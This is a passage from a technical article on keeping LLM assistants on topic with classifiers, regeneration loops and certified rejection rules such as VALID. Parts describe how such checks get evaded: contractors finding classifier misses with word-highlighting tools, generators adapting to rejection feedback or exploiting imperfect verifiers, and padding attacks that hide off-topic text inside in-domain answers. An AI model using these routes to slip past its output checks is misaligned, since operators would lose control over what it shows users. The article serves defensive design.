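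GPT-5.2 appears to have detected only about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries. It can surely distinguish banking from an unrelated subject such as poetry, so the queries were probably close to the topic boundary, or its prompt described that boundary badly. The researchers had another language model write the prompt for fairness. A carefully written allowlist might have done much better, as one did at Uber.

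**Persona Guardrail.** Pal and colleagues used the same model throughout but varied what they told it about each assistant. With only a general description, it detected 57.3% of off-topic messages. An allowlist raised this to 83.3%, and revising the list after studying the errors raised it to 93.5%. The share of all bad messages that got through fell from 25.0% to 4.7%, but this includes attacks, which were easier to detect than off-topic messages.

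The researchers also tested a revised list on messages they had not used in the revision, and it detected 93.6% of the off-topic ones. This is good evidence that they had not simply fitted the list to the test. However, both sets of messages came from the same process, so results might differ with real customers.

Many of the off-topic messages were hard cases, such as a request that was valid for one assistant but sent to another. The detection rate for off-topic messages ranged from 85.6% for the Slack assistant to 98.4% for the banking assistant. The banking assistant also had the highest false rejection rate, at 6.4%, while the travel assistant had the lowest, at 0.8%.

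In production, Uber reports a false rejection rate below 1% and a "false-allow rate" below 2%. It gives no counts and doesn't say what the second rate is a share of. If it is a share of the messages that should have been blocked, it is better than the benchmark result. If it is a share of all traffic, a guardrail that accepted everything would also achieve it whenever less than 2% of traffic should have been blocked. The system also rejects prompts that are too long, 2.1% of the total, before the classifier reads them, and the false rejection rate presumably excludes these.

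### Choosing the threshold

Developers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, a measure long used in medical testing:

J = detection rate − false rejection rate

J is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The developer calculates J at each possible threshold on a set of labelled texts and keeps the threshold with the highest J. The developer needs a separate labelled set to measure the final error rates.

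In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, J is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 for the looser setting and 0.96 − 0.06 = 0.90 for the stricter one. The stricter setting therefore scores higher, even though it detects only 3 more off-topic responses and rejects 38 more good ones.

This happens because J ignores how common off-topic texts are. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 requests are off-topic, and that a classifier detects 95% of them and rejects 5% of legitimate requests:

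Off-topic requests rejected: 200 × 0.95 = 190

Legitimate requests rejected: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

Legitimate share of rejections: 490 / (190 + 490) ≈ 72%

The classifier's J is 0.90, but nearly three in four of the requests it rejects are legitimate. If 20% of requests were off-topic, J would be the same, but only 17% of rejected requests would be legitimate. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of off-topic text than real traffic does. In Uber's test, about half of all messages deserved blocking, and 96.3% of the messages the guardrail blocked deserved it. If only 2% of messages deserved blocking and the error rates stayed the same, the 96.3% would fall to about 35%.

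Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, treat this property of J as an advantage. They want to use a classifier to compare how often different language models misbehave. The measured difference in rates equals the true difference multiplied by J, so a higher J gives a clearer comparison regardless of how common misbehaviour is.

Blocking responses is a different task, and the judge with the higher J is not always better for it. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A detects 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 others, while Judge B detects 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. Blocking with Judge A instead of Judge B would catch 16 more bad responses but also block 64 more good ones, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false rejection.

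An operator can put these costs into the choice of threshold. Let π be the share of texts that are off-topic, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate. If a miss costs m and a false rejection costs r, the average cost per text is

π × m × (1 − d) + (1 − π) × r × f

Maximising J is guaranteed to minimise this cost when π × m = (1 − π) × r. If 2% of traffic is off-topic, this condition holds only when a miss costs 49 times as much as a false rejection. That ratio seems implausible for a shop where a miss means the assistant occasionally writes a poem.

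Developers who can't quantify the harm of errors can set a limit on false rejections instead. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, finds this approach more flexible than Youden's J. To allow 1% false rejections, a developer could score 1,000 legitimate texts and set the threshold just above the tenth-lowest score. Setting the threshold this way takes only in-domain examples, which are easy to collect once a product has users. The developer still needs off-topic examples to find out how many the classifier will miss.

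A classifier's score also overstates the chance that a request is off-topic when such requests are rarer in real traffic than in the test data. Chua and colleagues' classifier estimates the probability that a request is off-topic, and they report that operators typically set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Its scores matched the true frequencies well on test data that was half off-topic. If only 2% of real requests are off-topic but the requests are otherwise similar, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 2% chance that a request is off-topic, and a score of 0.9 to about 16%. Operators should therefore recalibrate the scores on real traffic.

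### From requests to responses

Most of these error rates come from input checks. Chua et al. and Lakara et al. tested only users' requests. Of the 2,180 messages in Uber's full benchmark, 796 are from the assistant, but Pal et al. don't report error rates for them separately, so we can't tell from their 93.5% whether the output check works better or worse than the input check. The railway assistant checks both requests and responses, but no error rates were measured for either.

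A classifier that works on requests may not work on responses. Users write short, untidy questions, while language models tend to write long, fluent answers that repeat the question and add caveats. The railway assistant's team set a threshold of 0.5 for responses and only 0.3 for questions, possibly because a response based on the retrieved passages should resemble them more closely than a short question does.

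Fence's training data could make its classifier unreliable for checking outputs. All of the off-topic examples came from a language model and all of the legitimate ones from people. If the classifier learned to associate model-written text with the off-topic label, it could reject many good responses. The researchers tested it only on human queries, so their results would not reveal this problem.

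The best evidence on the shift from human-written to model-written text comes from hate-speech detection. *HateBench* (2025) tested eight detectors, several of them trained on human-written posts, on text from six language models. Most did better on model-written text than on human text, but the results depended heavily on which model had written it. Google's Perspective detector had an F1 score of 0.679 on human text, 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from GPT-4.

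Perspective's accuracy on harmless text fell from 0.815 for GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for GPT-4, partly because about 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. A topic classifier could make the same kind of mistake if a new generator often explained bank fees with cooking metaphors. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and confirmed its overall findings, though they thought the original results were slightly overestimated.

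Developers can get training examples for an output check from the generator. They can send it permitted and off-topic requests with the checks switched off, then have people label the responses. The generator will usually answer many of the off-topic requests, so off-topic responses are easier to collect than off-topic messages from real users. The developers can then set a separate threshold for responses, and should retest it whenever they replace the generator.

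## Rejecting a response and generating another

When an output check rejects a response, the system can send the fixed refusal immediately or generate another response. If the classifier rejected a good answer by mistake, the user may still get an answer from the second attempt. But each new attempt also adds a chance that the classifier will miss an off-topic response.

### The regeneration loop

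The loop takes a request x, a threshold and an attempt cap T:

1. Draw a response y from the generator.
2. Score y with the domain classifier.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, show y to the user and stop.
4. Otherwise discard y and, if the loop has drawn fewer than T responses, return to step 1.
5. After T rejections, return the abstention.

Emde and colleagues use the same loop with an acceptance rule that provably limits off-topic output. This limit loosens in proportion to T.

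With T = 1 the loop is a plain veto. With no cap, it samples from the generator's own distribution restricted to the responses that the classifier accepts. To see why, let a be the probability that the classifier accepts a single draw. The loop delivers a particular acceptable response y on attempt t if it rejects t − 1 draws and then draws y, which happens with probability (1 − a)^(t−1) × P(y | x). Adding up all the attempts gives

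P(loop delivers y | x) = P(y | x) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = P(y | x) / a

Redrawing until the classifier accepts a response multiplies the probability of every accepted response, including off-topic ones the classifier misses, by the same factor, 1/a. Here a is the probability that the classifier accepts a single draw. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this result in its analysis of redrawing with an imperfect classifier.

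In the earlier example of a request for Python code, the response began with "Sorry" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "Here" 10%, and only "Sorry" led to a refusal. Suppose the classifier rejects the code that follows "Sure" but misses the code that follows "Here". With a plain veto, 10% of users see code. With unlimited redrawing, about 14% do (0.1/0.7), because some users whose first draw began with "Sure" now get a response that begins with "Here".

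### The error rate of the loop

Let p be the probability that the generator's response to a given request is off-topic, m the miss rate and f the false rejection rate. A draw can end in three ways:

- The classifier accepts an off-topic response, with probability pm.
- The classifier accepts an in-domain response, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).
- The classifier rejects the response, with probability 1 − a, where a = pm + (1 − p)(1 − f).

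The loop shows an off-topic response on attempt t with probability (1 − a)^(t−1) × pm. The sum over T attempts is

P(off-topic response shown) = pm × [1 − (1 − a)^T] / a

The fraction [1 − (1 − a)^T] / a is also the average number of draws, so the loop's error is pm times that average.

The table uses a miss rate of 2% and a false rejection rate of 5%, with rounded results.

| p | Attempt cap | Off-topic response shown | In-domain response shown | Abstention | Average draws |
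|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1% | 90.3% | 9.7% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | None | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 93.4% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 8.3% | 20.8% | 70.9% | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | None | 28.6% | 71.4% | 0% | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0% | 0% | 98.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 9.6% | 0% | 90.4% | 4.8 |
| 1 | None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 |

An ordinary shopping question might produce an off-topic response 5% of the time (p = 0.05). Retrying nearly eliminates abstentions and leaves the error rate at about 0.1%. A request for a Python function might have p = 0.95 if the generator declines only one time in twenty. If the classifier misses 2% of off-topic responses, 8.3% of users making that request see one when the system allows up to five attempts, and 28.6% see one when there is no cap. When p = 1, every response the classifier accepts is off topic,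 so the loop can end only in an abstention or an error.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for systems that attempt a problem repeatedly and submit an answer that a verifier accepts. A verifier is any automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a second language model. In Iyengar's version, the probability of a correct answer rises with the number of attempts until it reaches a ceiling set by the verifier's errors. The equivalent ceiling for the Python request is 71.4%.

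### When another attempt is worthwhile

Suppose an in-domain response is worth g to the operator, an off-topic one costs c, and an abstention counts as zero. Leaving aside the price of generating text, another draw is worthwhile when

(1 − p)(1 − f) × g > pm × c

Retrying is worthwhile for the ordinary shopping question unless an off-topic response does about 900 times as much harm as a good response does good. For the Python request, the limit is 2.5 times. When p = 1, retrying is never worthwhile.

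Retrying is less useful than even 2.5 suggests, because the in-domain response to a request for Python is usually a polite refusal, which the abstention already provides. Retrying such a request helps only when a useful on-topic answer exists, as it did for the customer who needed a laptop for her programming course.

An operator doesn't know p for a new request, but each rejection is evidence that p is high. In an example with the same classifier as before, 900 of 1,000 requests are ordinary (p = 0.05) and 100 are like the Python request (p = 0.95).

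| Attempt | Requests that reach it | Ordinary requests answered on topic | Off-topic responses shown | Off-topic share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 812 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 180 | 78 | 1.9 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 96 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 12% |
| 4 | 82 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 25% |

The second attempt gets an accepted response for 78 ordinary requests and lets through about two off-topic responses. The fourth attempt gets one for fewer than one ordinary request and lets through almost as many off-topic responses as the second. This is because nearly all the ordinary requests have already had a response accepted by then, not because the classifier gets worse.

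Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had language models write up to 200 solutions to each problem in a standard benchmark. They accepted a solution if it passed the benchmark's own tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it worked. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts, since models solved the easy problems early and the hard ones remained. This share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if generating text was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts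 was zero.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the same effect. In the notation used here, the off-topic share of accepted responses is pm/a. If a request first passes on attempt N, a can be roughly estimated as 1/N, so the share is about pmN. With p near 1 and a miss rate of 2%, a response that passes only on the tenth attempt has about a 20% chance of being off-topic. The paper concerns mathematics, where human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more errors among those that had taken more attempts. Language model judges underestimated the problem, which is a reason for operators to have people audit responses that passed only after many attempts.

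For most products a cap of two attempts seems sensible, and three may be reasonable if off-topic answers do little harm. The operator can also base the cap on the input check, so that a request that clearly passes could get two or three attempts and one that barely passes gets one. The cap doesn't limit a user who resends a request, because each new message starts a new loop.

### When the draws are not independent

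The formula assumes that draws are independent and share the same p, m and f. This assumption fails at temperatures near zero, where the draws are nearly identical. An operator who has lowered the temperature for consistency needs to raise it for retries or change the prompt, or the loop will generate near-copies of the rejected response.

At ordinary temperatures, responses to the same request resemble each other, so the classifier tends to repeat its errors. In an extreme case, the 2% miss rate could mean that the classifier misses every off-topic response to 2% of requests and none to the rest. With p = 0.95, the loop would then show an off-topic response to 1.9% of users, whether it stopped after one attempt or retried without a cap. The independence formula gives 28.6% for the uncapped loop. Repeated misses therefore make retrying safer on average than the formula implies, although anyone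 who finds a request in that 2% will get an off-topic answer almost every time.

Retrying is less useful when the classifier repeatedly rejects good answers to the same request. If it rejects every good answer to 5% of ordinary requests, further attempts won't help the customers who made those requests.

In Iyengar's data, the independence assumption greatly overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from one mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution to 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The same probably happens with topics. A generator that refuses 5% of off-topic requests may refuse some kinds nearly always and others never.

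A second classifier may not catch what the first repeatedly misses. Iyengar also examined eight language models acting as judges of mathematical answers, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of them. Taking a majority vote of nine judge calls, instead of using a single call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, however, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by about a quarter. Voting helps when most judges reject most wrong answers, but it can make results worse when the judges tend to accept the same ones.

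An operator can measure how strongly errors are correlated across responses to the same request. The operator takes a few hundred requests whose first response the classifier rejected, generates ten more responses to each, has people label them, and counts the errors per request to see how they cluster. This lets the operator find the pattern before users do.

### An early test on stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually careful study of this kind of loop, conducted at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The generator read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. This rule restricts content rather than subject, but the loop works the same way.

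The classifier was a fine-tuned encoder with 304 million parameters, and the team trained each version on 166,210 labelled examples. They improved it in three rounds by adding examples designed to get past it. Contractors first wrote injurious sentences that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased those sentences, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

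The researchers chose the threshold by having contractors compare filtered and unfiltered sentences. They picked the strictest setting at which they could still be confident that people would prefer the filtered text at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The resulting classifiers rejected any sentence with an injury score above roughly 0.2%.

Each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 examples that contained an injury in a set of 100,033 ordinary examples. The false rejection rate was about 25%, which few operators could accept if the system simply withheld rejected responses, but generating another response made it tolerable. The system tried up to 100 times for each prompt, and the evaluation counted a failure to produce anything as a loss. People still preferred the filtered sentence over the unfiltered one between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, so filtering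 had almost no effect on quality.

For the final classifier, p is about 0.024, m about 0.0008 and f about 0.245, so the formula gives an acceptance rate of 0.74. If all prompts were alike, the loop without a cap would show an injury about 2.7 times in 100,000, compared with about 2,400 times in 100,000 for the unfiltered generator. The first estimate is based on two misses, so the true rate could plausibly be more than three times as high.

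Prompts probably differed, though. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random examples but 50 to 60% of the sentences proposed during redrawing, probably because prompts leading towards violence needed many more attempts and so contributed many more rejected sentences. If so, each accepted sentence took 2 to 2.5 draws on average, instead of the 1.3 that a uniform 25% rejection rate would imply.

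The strict threshold worked because almost any story can continue without an injury. The researchers doubted that the result would carry over to open-ended generation. Ordinary requests to a shopping assistant may resemble their stories in this way, since most questions about products have many acceptable answers, but a request for Python code does not resemble them.

The very low miss rate on ordinary text is also weak evidence of how well the classifier handles deliberate attacks. After all three rounds of training, contractors using the tool still found a new miss every 26 minutes on average.

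### Cost and delay

Retries use the most tokens on the requests that the operator least wants to serve. With the earlier token estimates and a cap of five draws, an ordinary request (about 250 tokens per draw) uses about 275 tokens on average. The Python request (2,000 tokens per draw) uses about 8,800 and usually ends in an abstention.

A common alternative to redrawing is best-of-N, in which the system draws a fixed number of responses and returns the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, redrawing until acceptance gives more accurate answers than best-of-N for the same average amount of computation. Best-of-N also always returns a response, so when every candidate is off-topic, the user still gets the highest-scoring one unless the operator also sets a minimum score.

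Stopping at the first accepted response also costs less than drawing a full set. Iyengar tested this on programming-contest problems and reached about the same success rate while spending 5 to 25% less. The savings were modest because the models never solved most of the problems, so the loop usually ran to its limit. The savings would be far larger for a shopping assistant whose first response usually passes.

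Redrawing adds delay because each draw has to wait for the previous rejection. If a response takes four seconds to generate, a user may wait twenty seconds under a cap of five draws. The operator could draw two responses at once and show whichever passes, but this would double the generation compute for every request to save about one ordinary customer in ten from waiting for a second draw.

A system can also backtrack, deleting only the end of a rejected response and regenerating from there. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested this with CodeLlama, a model for writing code. Raising the limits on backtracking from 4 to 10 did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The researchers suspect that unnecessary rewriting gave an imperfect generator more chances to make mistakes.

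The operator should choose the rejection threshold and the maximum number of attempts together, because a strict threshold causes more false rejections and retries can make up for some of them. In one of Iyengar's tests, an AI agent fixed 32.5% of software faults when the system submitted its only attempt unchecked, but 25.1% when a verifier could reject it. The best results came from using no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. That test scored an abstention the same as a wrong answer. For a topic check, an abstention is usually much better than an off-topic response, so allowing only one attempt and letting the classifier reject it can still be the right choice.

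Dorner and colleagues also prove that an operator generally cannot predict a classifier's performance at a strict threshold from its performance at a lenient one. Two classifiers can perform identically when they accept almost everything but very differently at a strict threshold, because performance there depends on the few off-topic texts with the highest scores. An operator who plans to use a strict threshold with many retries has to test that exact setting.

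### Telling the generator why it failed

So far the loop has been blind: it sends the same request again and hopes for a different response. Many systems instead tell the generator what was wrong. The open-source toolkit Guardrails AI offers both feedback and simpler responses to a failed check, as Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* documents. The main settings are:

| Setting | Effect after a failed check |
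|---|---|
| `REASK` | Sends the generator a new prompt that includes the reason for the failure |
| `FIX` | Edits the response automatically, for example by removing a sentence |
| `FIX_REASK` | Edits the response, checks it again, and asks the generator only if it still fails |
| `REFRAIN` | Returns nothing |
| `EXCEPTION` | Raises an error for the operator's software to handle |
| `NOOP` | Returns the response unchanged and logs the failure |

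A separate setting, `num_reasks`, limits retries, so the attempt cap T is `num_reasks` plus one. One example in the Guardrails AI documentation sets it to 1, which allows two attempts. For a topic check, `REFRAIN` followed by a fixed message gives an ordinary abstention, and `FIX` could remove a pasta recipe from an otherwise useful answer about overdraft fees. `NOOP` resembles Uber's shadow mode.

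Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, built an interview chatbot with a more elaborate regeneration loop. The bot asked people how they had used AI in job interviews, working through six groups of questions. Its allowed topic was therefore very narrow and changed with each new question. A second prompted model, the quality auditor, checked each message before the bot sent it. The auditor received the current question, keywords for that topic and keywords for the other topics, which the bot was supposed to avoid. It returned a short reason, a confidence score and a flag that could trigger regeneration.

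The system also had prompts for rewriting a message as exactly one on-topic question. One prompt included the findings of another auditor, which tracked the follow-up questions the bot still had to ask. With that prompt, the rewriting model received the original message, what was missing and a suggested question.

The researchers added the audits because an early version without them drifted off topic, skipped follow-up questions and barely finished a single interview. With both audits, every interview in their pilot finished and covered all the topics. It is unclear from the pilot how much of the improvement came from regeneration, because the auditor that tracked follow-ups also decided when the bot could move on. But retries suit an interviewer well because it always has an on-topic question to ask.

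Feedback changes the calculation because the second response no longer comes from the same distribution as the first. It should lower p, because the generator's input now includes the fact that its first response was rejected as off topic. It may also raise m if the generator adapts to the classifier's criteria. The table gives invented figures for the second attempt at the Python request, with a false rejection rate of 5%.

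| Second attempt | p | m | Off-topic response shown | In-domain response shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind redraw | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Feedback, same miss rate | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.0% | 47.5% |
| Feedback, higher miss rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10.0% | 47.5% |

Feedback is clearly better if the miss rate stays the same. But in this example, a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 3.8% would cancel the reduction in off-topic responses, even though the share of in-domain responses would still be ten times higher.

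The miss rate could rise even without any intent to deceive, because a generator that receives both the user's request and a correction will tend to write something that satisfies both. If it is told that its answer was "not about shopping", it might put the same Python function inside a laptop recommendation. If it is told which words caused the rejection, it might avoid only those words. In the toolkit's own example, when a response contains one banned word, the error message sent to the generator lists every banned word.

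Ziegler and colleagues provide some evidence on how much such details help, though they tested people, not language models. Contractors who could see only the classifier's score took 20 minutes on average to find an example that the original classifier missed. With a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, they took 13 minutes. Against the final classifier, the tool cut the average time from 44 minutes to 26.

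A generator retains information from a rejection only if the rejection message stays in the conversation or the developers later train on it. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit its weaknesses. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping rejected drafts and error messages out of the conversation history and training data.

The safest feedback to give the generator after a rejection restates the permitted subject and leaves out the score, the flagged words and the classifier's reasoning. It can also include an instruction to decline if the request has no on-topic answer. The operator should measure the classifier's miss rate on second attempts separately, because tests on first drafts alone don't include text written in response to a rejection.

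## Rejection rules that bound off-topic output for every prompt

A classifier's miss rate is measured on test data, but a determined user can keep trying new prompts until one works. Emde and colleagues designed VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal), an acceptance rule for the regeneration loop that limits the probability of each off-topic response, whatever the user types. The limit is proved mathematically, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, it applies to each response separately and does not limit the total probability of an off-topic response.

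### The origin in copyright

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) aim to stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" model trained without the work in question. If the safe model is about as likely as the main model to write a passage, any resemblance to the work is a coincidence, but the main model may have memorised the work if it is far more likely to write the passage.

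Their algorithm draws a response y to the prompt x from the main model p and accepts it only if

log₂ [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] ≤ k

for every safe model q. Otherwise it draws again, with no attempt cap. Two safe models are enough if each work appears only once in the data. Developers split the data in half and train one model on each half, so every work is missing from one of them.

Redrawing without a cap divides the probability of each accepted response by a, the chance that a single draw passes. The guarantee is therefore

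P(y delivered | x) ≤ (2^k / a) × q(y | x)

Both a and q(y | x) depend on the prompt, so a user can weaken the limit in two ways. The user can find a prompt for which few draws pass, or make the safe model likely to write the text too, for example by pasting the text into the prompt and asking for a copy. Vyas and colleagues consider the second case reasonable, since a word processor doesn't infringe copyright when someone pastes text into it. An operator who wants to keep a shopping assistant on topic would be less willing to accept such copying.

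In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) constructs a training procedure for which a related algorithm by Vyas and colleagues is certain to return a protected work word for word when the prompt describes only the work's ideas. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because its limit depends on the prompt and is too loose for this one to restrict the output.

### The rule and its proof

VALID replaces the safe models with one guide model, G, a small language model trained only on in-domain text. G computes the probability of a response without receiving the prompt. For example, a guide trained on medical answers assigns a Python function a very low probability, much lower than a general model does when prompted to write it.

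The loop draws a response y of N tokens from the generator L and accepts it if

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

A response passes when the left side is low enough. The threshold k is in bits per token, and it is multiplied by N because the ratio grows with length. If L gives every token twice the probability that G does, the ratio is 2 for one token and about a million for twenty, so a fixed limit would reject long answers just for being long. After T rejections, the system abstains.

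The proof takes a few lines. Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system delivers y. If the rule rejects y, this is zero. If the rule accepts y, the chance that the loop reaches any given attempt and draws y there is at most L(y | x). Adding up T attempts gives

M(y | x) ≤ T × L(y | x)

Acceptance also means that L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). Substituting this gives

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

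The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt x, because G never receives x, the operator fixes k and T in advance, and N depends only on the response. A prompt can change L(y | x), but the system calculates that probability and rejects the response if it is too high. The attempt cap replaces the factor 1/a, which a user could influence, with the constant T.

Emde and colleagues call the limit for a single response an atomic certificate. A domain certificate, written ε, is the largest atomic certificate over the forbidden set F. The proof works for any guide model, but a poor guide produces limits that are too high to be useful, possibly above 1.

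The rule requires the generator's probability for every token of the response. An operator can calculate these probabilities when running an open model, but cannot apply the rule to a model rented through a service that returns only text.

### A worked example

Suppose L gives each token of two 20-token responses a probability of 0.1. G gives each token 0.05 in the in-domain response and 0.01 in the off-topic one. The operator sets k = 2 and T = 5.

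| | In-domain response | Off-topic response |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio L/G per token | 2 | 10 |
| Bits per token | 1 | 3.3 |
| Verdict at k = 2 | Accept | Reject |
| Probability of one draw from L | 10^-20 | 10^-20 |
| Upper limit under VALID | 5.2 × 10^-14 | 5.5 × 10^-28 |

The off-topic limit is

2^40 × 5 × 0.01^20 ≈ 5.5 × 10^-28

This is about 18 million times smaller than the response's probability under L. The in-domain limit is far above that probability, so it does not restrict the response.

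With this prompt, the rule rejects the off-topic response, so the system never delivers it. The limit matters for other prompts. For the rule to accept the same response, a prompt would have to lower L's average probability to 0.04 per token, four times G's. L would then produce the response with probability 0.04^20 on each attempt, and five attempts give the limit in the table.

Each additional token in an off-topic response makes the limit 25 times lower, so the limit gives little protection against short ones. It is 0.2 for an off-topic response of one token and about 0.0003 for one of three tokens.

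The generator's temperature also affects the scores. Near zero, L assigns a probability close to 1 to each token it picks, so the in-domain response would score 4.3 bits per token and the rule would reject it at k = 2. Raising k to 5 would let it through and still reject the off-topic response, which scores 6.6 bits, but the off-topic limit would rise to about 6 × 10^-10. An operator who lowers the temperature to make answers more consistent therefore has to choose k again and may end up with a weaker certificate.

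### What an attacker has to do

In an appendix, Emde and colleagues consider the response "The cow drinks milk" after three prompts. The sentence is fairly likely after "What does a cow drink?", less likely after "Which animal drinks milk?", and almost certain after an instruction to repeat it. If the rule rejects the sentence after the first prompt, it will also reject it after the instruction to repeat, because L's probability is higher and G's is the same. The rule might accept the sentence only after the second prompt, where L's probability is lower.

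An ordinary attack tries to make the forbidden text as likely as possible. Against VALID, the attacker has to make the text likely but keep its likelihood under a limit that depends on G, and normally sees only whether a response arrived. This should make attacks harder, although the researchers argue this without testing real attacks. VALID will not return a response whose likelihood exceeds its limit, however good the attack is.

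They do identify one promising approach, which is to ask the generator for text to which G assigns high probability, followed by the forbidden text. The rule averages over the whole response, so text with a low ratio can offset text with a high one. In the example, an in-domain token adds 1 bit and an off-topic token adds 3.3, so a 100-token response can contain 43 off-topic tokens and still pass. A banking assistant's explanation of an overdraft fee could therefore include a short pasta recipe.

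Repetition might also work as padding. In Emde and colleagues' experiment on news about computers, repetitions of strings such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" had the highest probability under both models. They think G is extremely unlikely to generate coherent forbidden content, since its training data contained none. But in an attack, L generates the text and G only scores it.

### Three experiments

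Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. They trained each guide model from scratch.

| Subject | Generator | Guide model's parameters | Off-topic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 34 million | Film reviews, general prose and Bible text |
| News about computers | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 109 million | The same, plus other news topics |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to general-knowledge questions |

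When k was set so that the rule rejected 10% of in-domain texts, 95% of the off-topic texts in each of the three experiments had an upper limit below 10^-10. For the medical system, the median limit was about 10^24 times smaller than the probability that L gave the same text after its ordinary prompt. This comparison probably understates the improvement, because an adversarial prompt could make the text much more likely under L.

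The rule also classified texts well. At the threshold with the highest Youden's J, the medical system rejected 99% of off-topic texts and 1% of in-domain ones.

A domain certificate is harder to obtain because the single worst off-topic text determines it. The medical system reached 10^-5 with one attempt and a false rejection rate of 15%. Short answers have the loosest limits, and the researchers had already removed answers of fewer than ten tokens, along with ambiguous ones such as "10 million people every year", which could describe either tourism or a disease. The certificate therefore doesn't cover very short responses, which a real assistant often gives.

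PubMedQA is a set of 1,000 medical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, each accompanied by a longer written answer. L alone chose the right option 73.4% of the time. For the certified score, a question counted only if L chose correctly and the rule also accepted the benchmark's written answer. This score was 66.7% at a certificate of 10^-5 and 47.7% at 10^-10. The drop from 73.4% reflects how often the rule rejects good reference answers and doesn't measure the quality of the system's own answers.

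The guide was trained on PubMedQA's training questions, which gave it an advantage on that benchmark. On MMLU's medical exam questions, the certified score was only 37.1% even at ε = 1, a limit that every system meets because no probability exceeds 1. At ε = 10^-10, it was 14.1%. Emde and colleagues found that the guide assigned unusually low probabilities to many exam answers, and they suggest training it on similar text. The same problem is likely whenever customers' questions need answers in a style missing from the guide's training data.

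A guide with 27 million parameters did clearly worse than the one with 184 million, but a guide with 60 million sometimes did better than both. The researchers suspect that the largest guide began to memorise its limited training data.

The guide only has to recognise a good answer, which is easier than writing one. It has no training in other subjects, so it might stay on topic if it answered questions itself, but its answers could be less reliable than a general model's. On an artificial task of sorting characters, a small model trained only on that task produced valid sequences 60 to 67% of the time, compared with 91 to 93% for a more general model.

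### Raising the attempt cap

Most of these results use a single attempt. In another appendix, Emde and colleagues tried caps of up to five attempts on the medical system. With five attempts and k above 2, the false rejection rate was about half the rate with one attempt. The limit on each response became five times looser, which matters little when the limit is 10^-28. An operator could also keep the limit unchanged by lowering k slightly. For a 20-token response with five attempts, the reduction is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits in total, or about 0.12 bits per token.

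Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, found the same pattern and recommend setting T as high as the acceptable delay allows. That advice follows from the certificate but doesn't account for the loop's total error, so the argument for a cap of two or three still holds.

### Starting from a pretrained guide

A guide trained from scratch learns little about language in general, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. They call the approach PRISM. An ordinary pretrained model makes a bad guide because it also gives off-topic text a high probability, so they train it on 20,000 medical answers and about 20,000 off-topic ones.

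They compare four training objectives. In the formulas, y⁺ is an in-domain response, y⁻ is an off-topic one, E is an average over the training data, and R is a frozen reference copy of the model. Training minimizes each objective.

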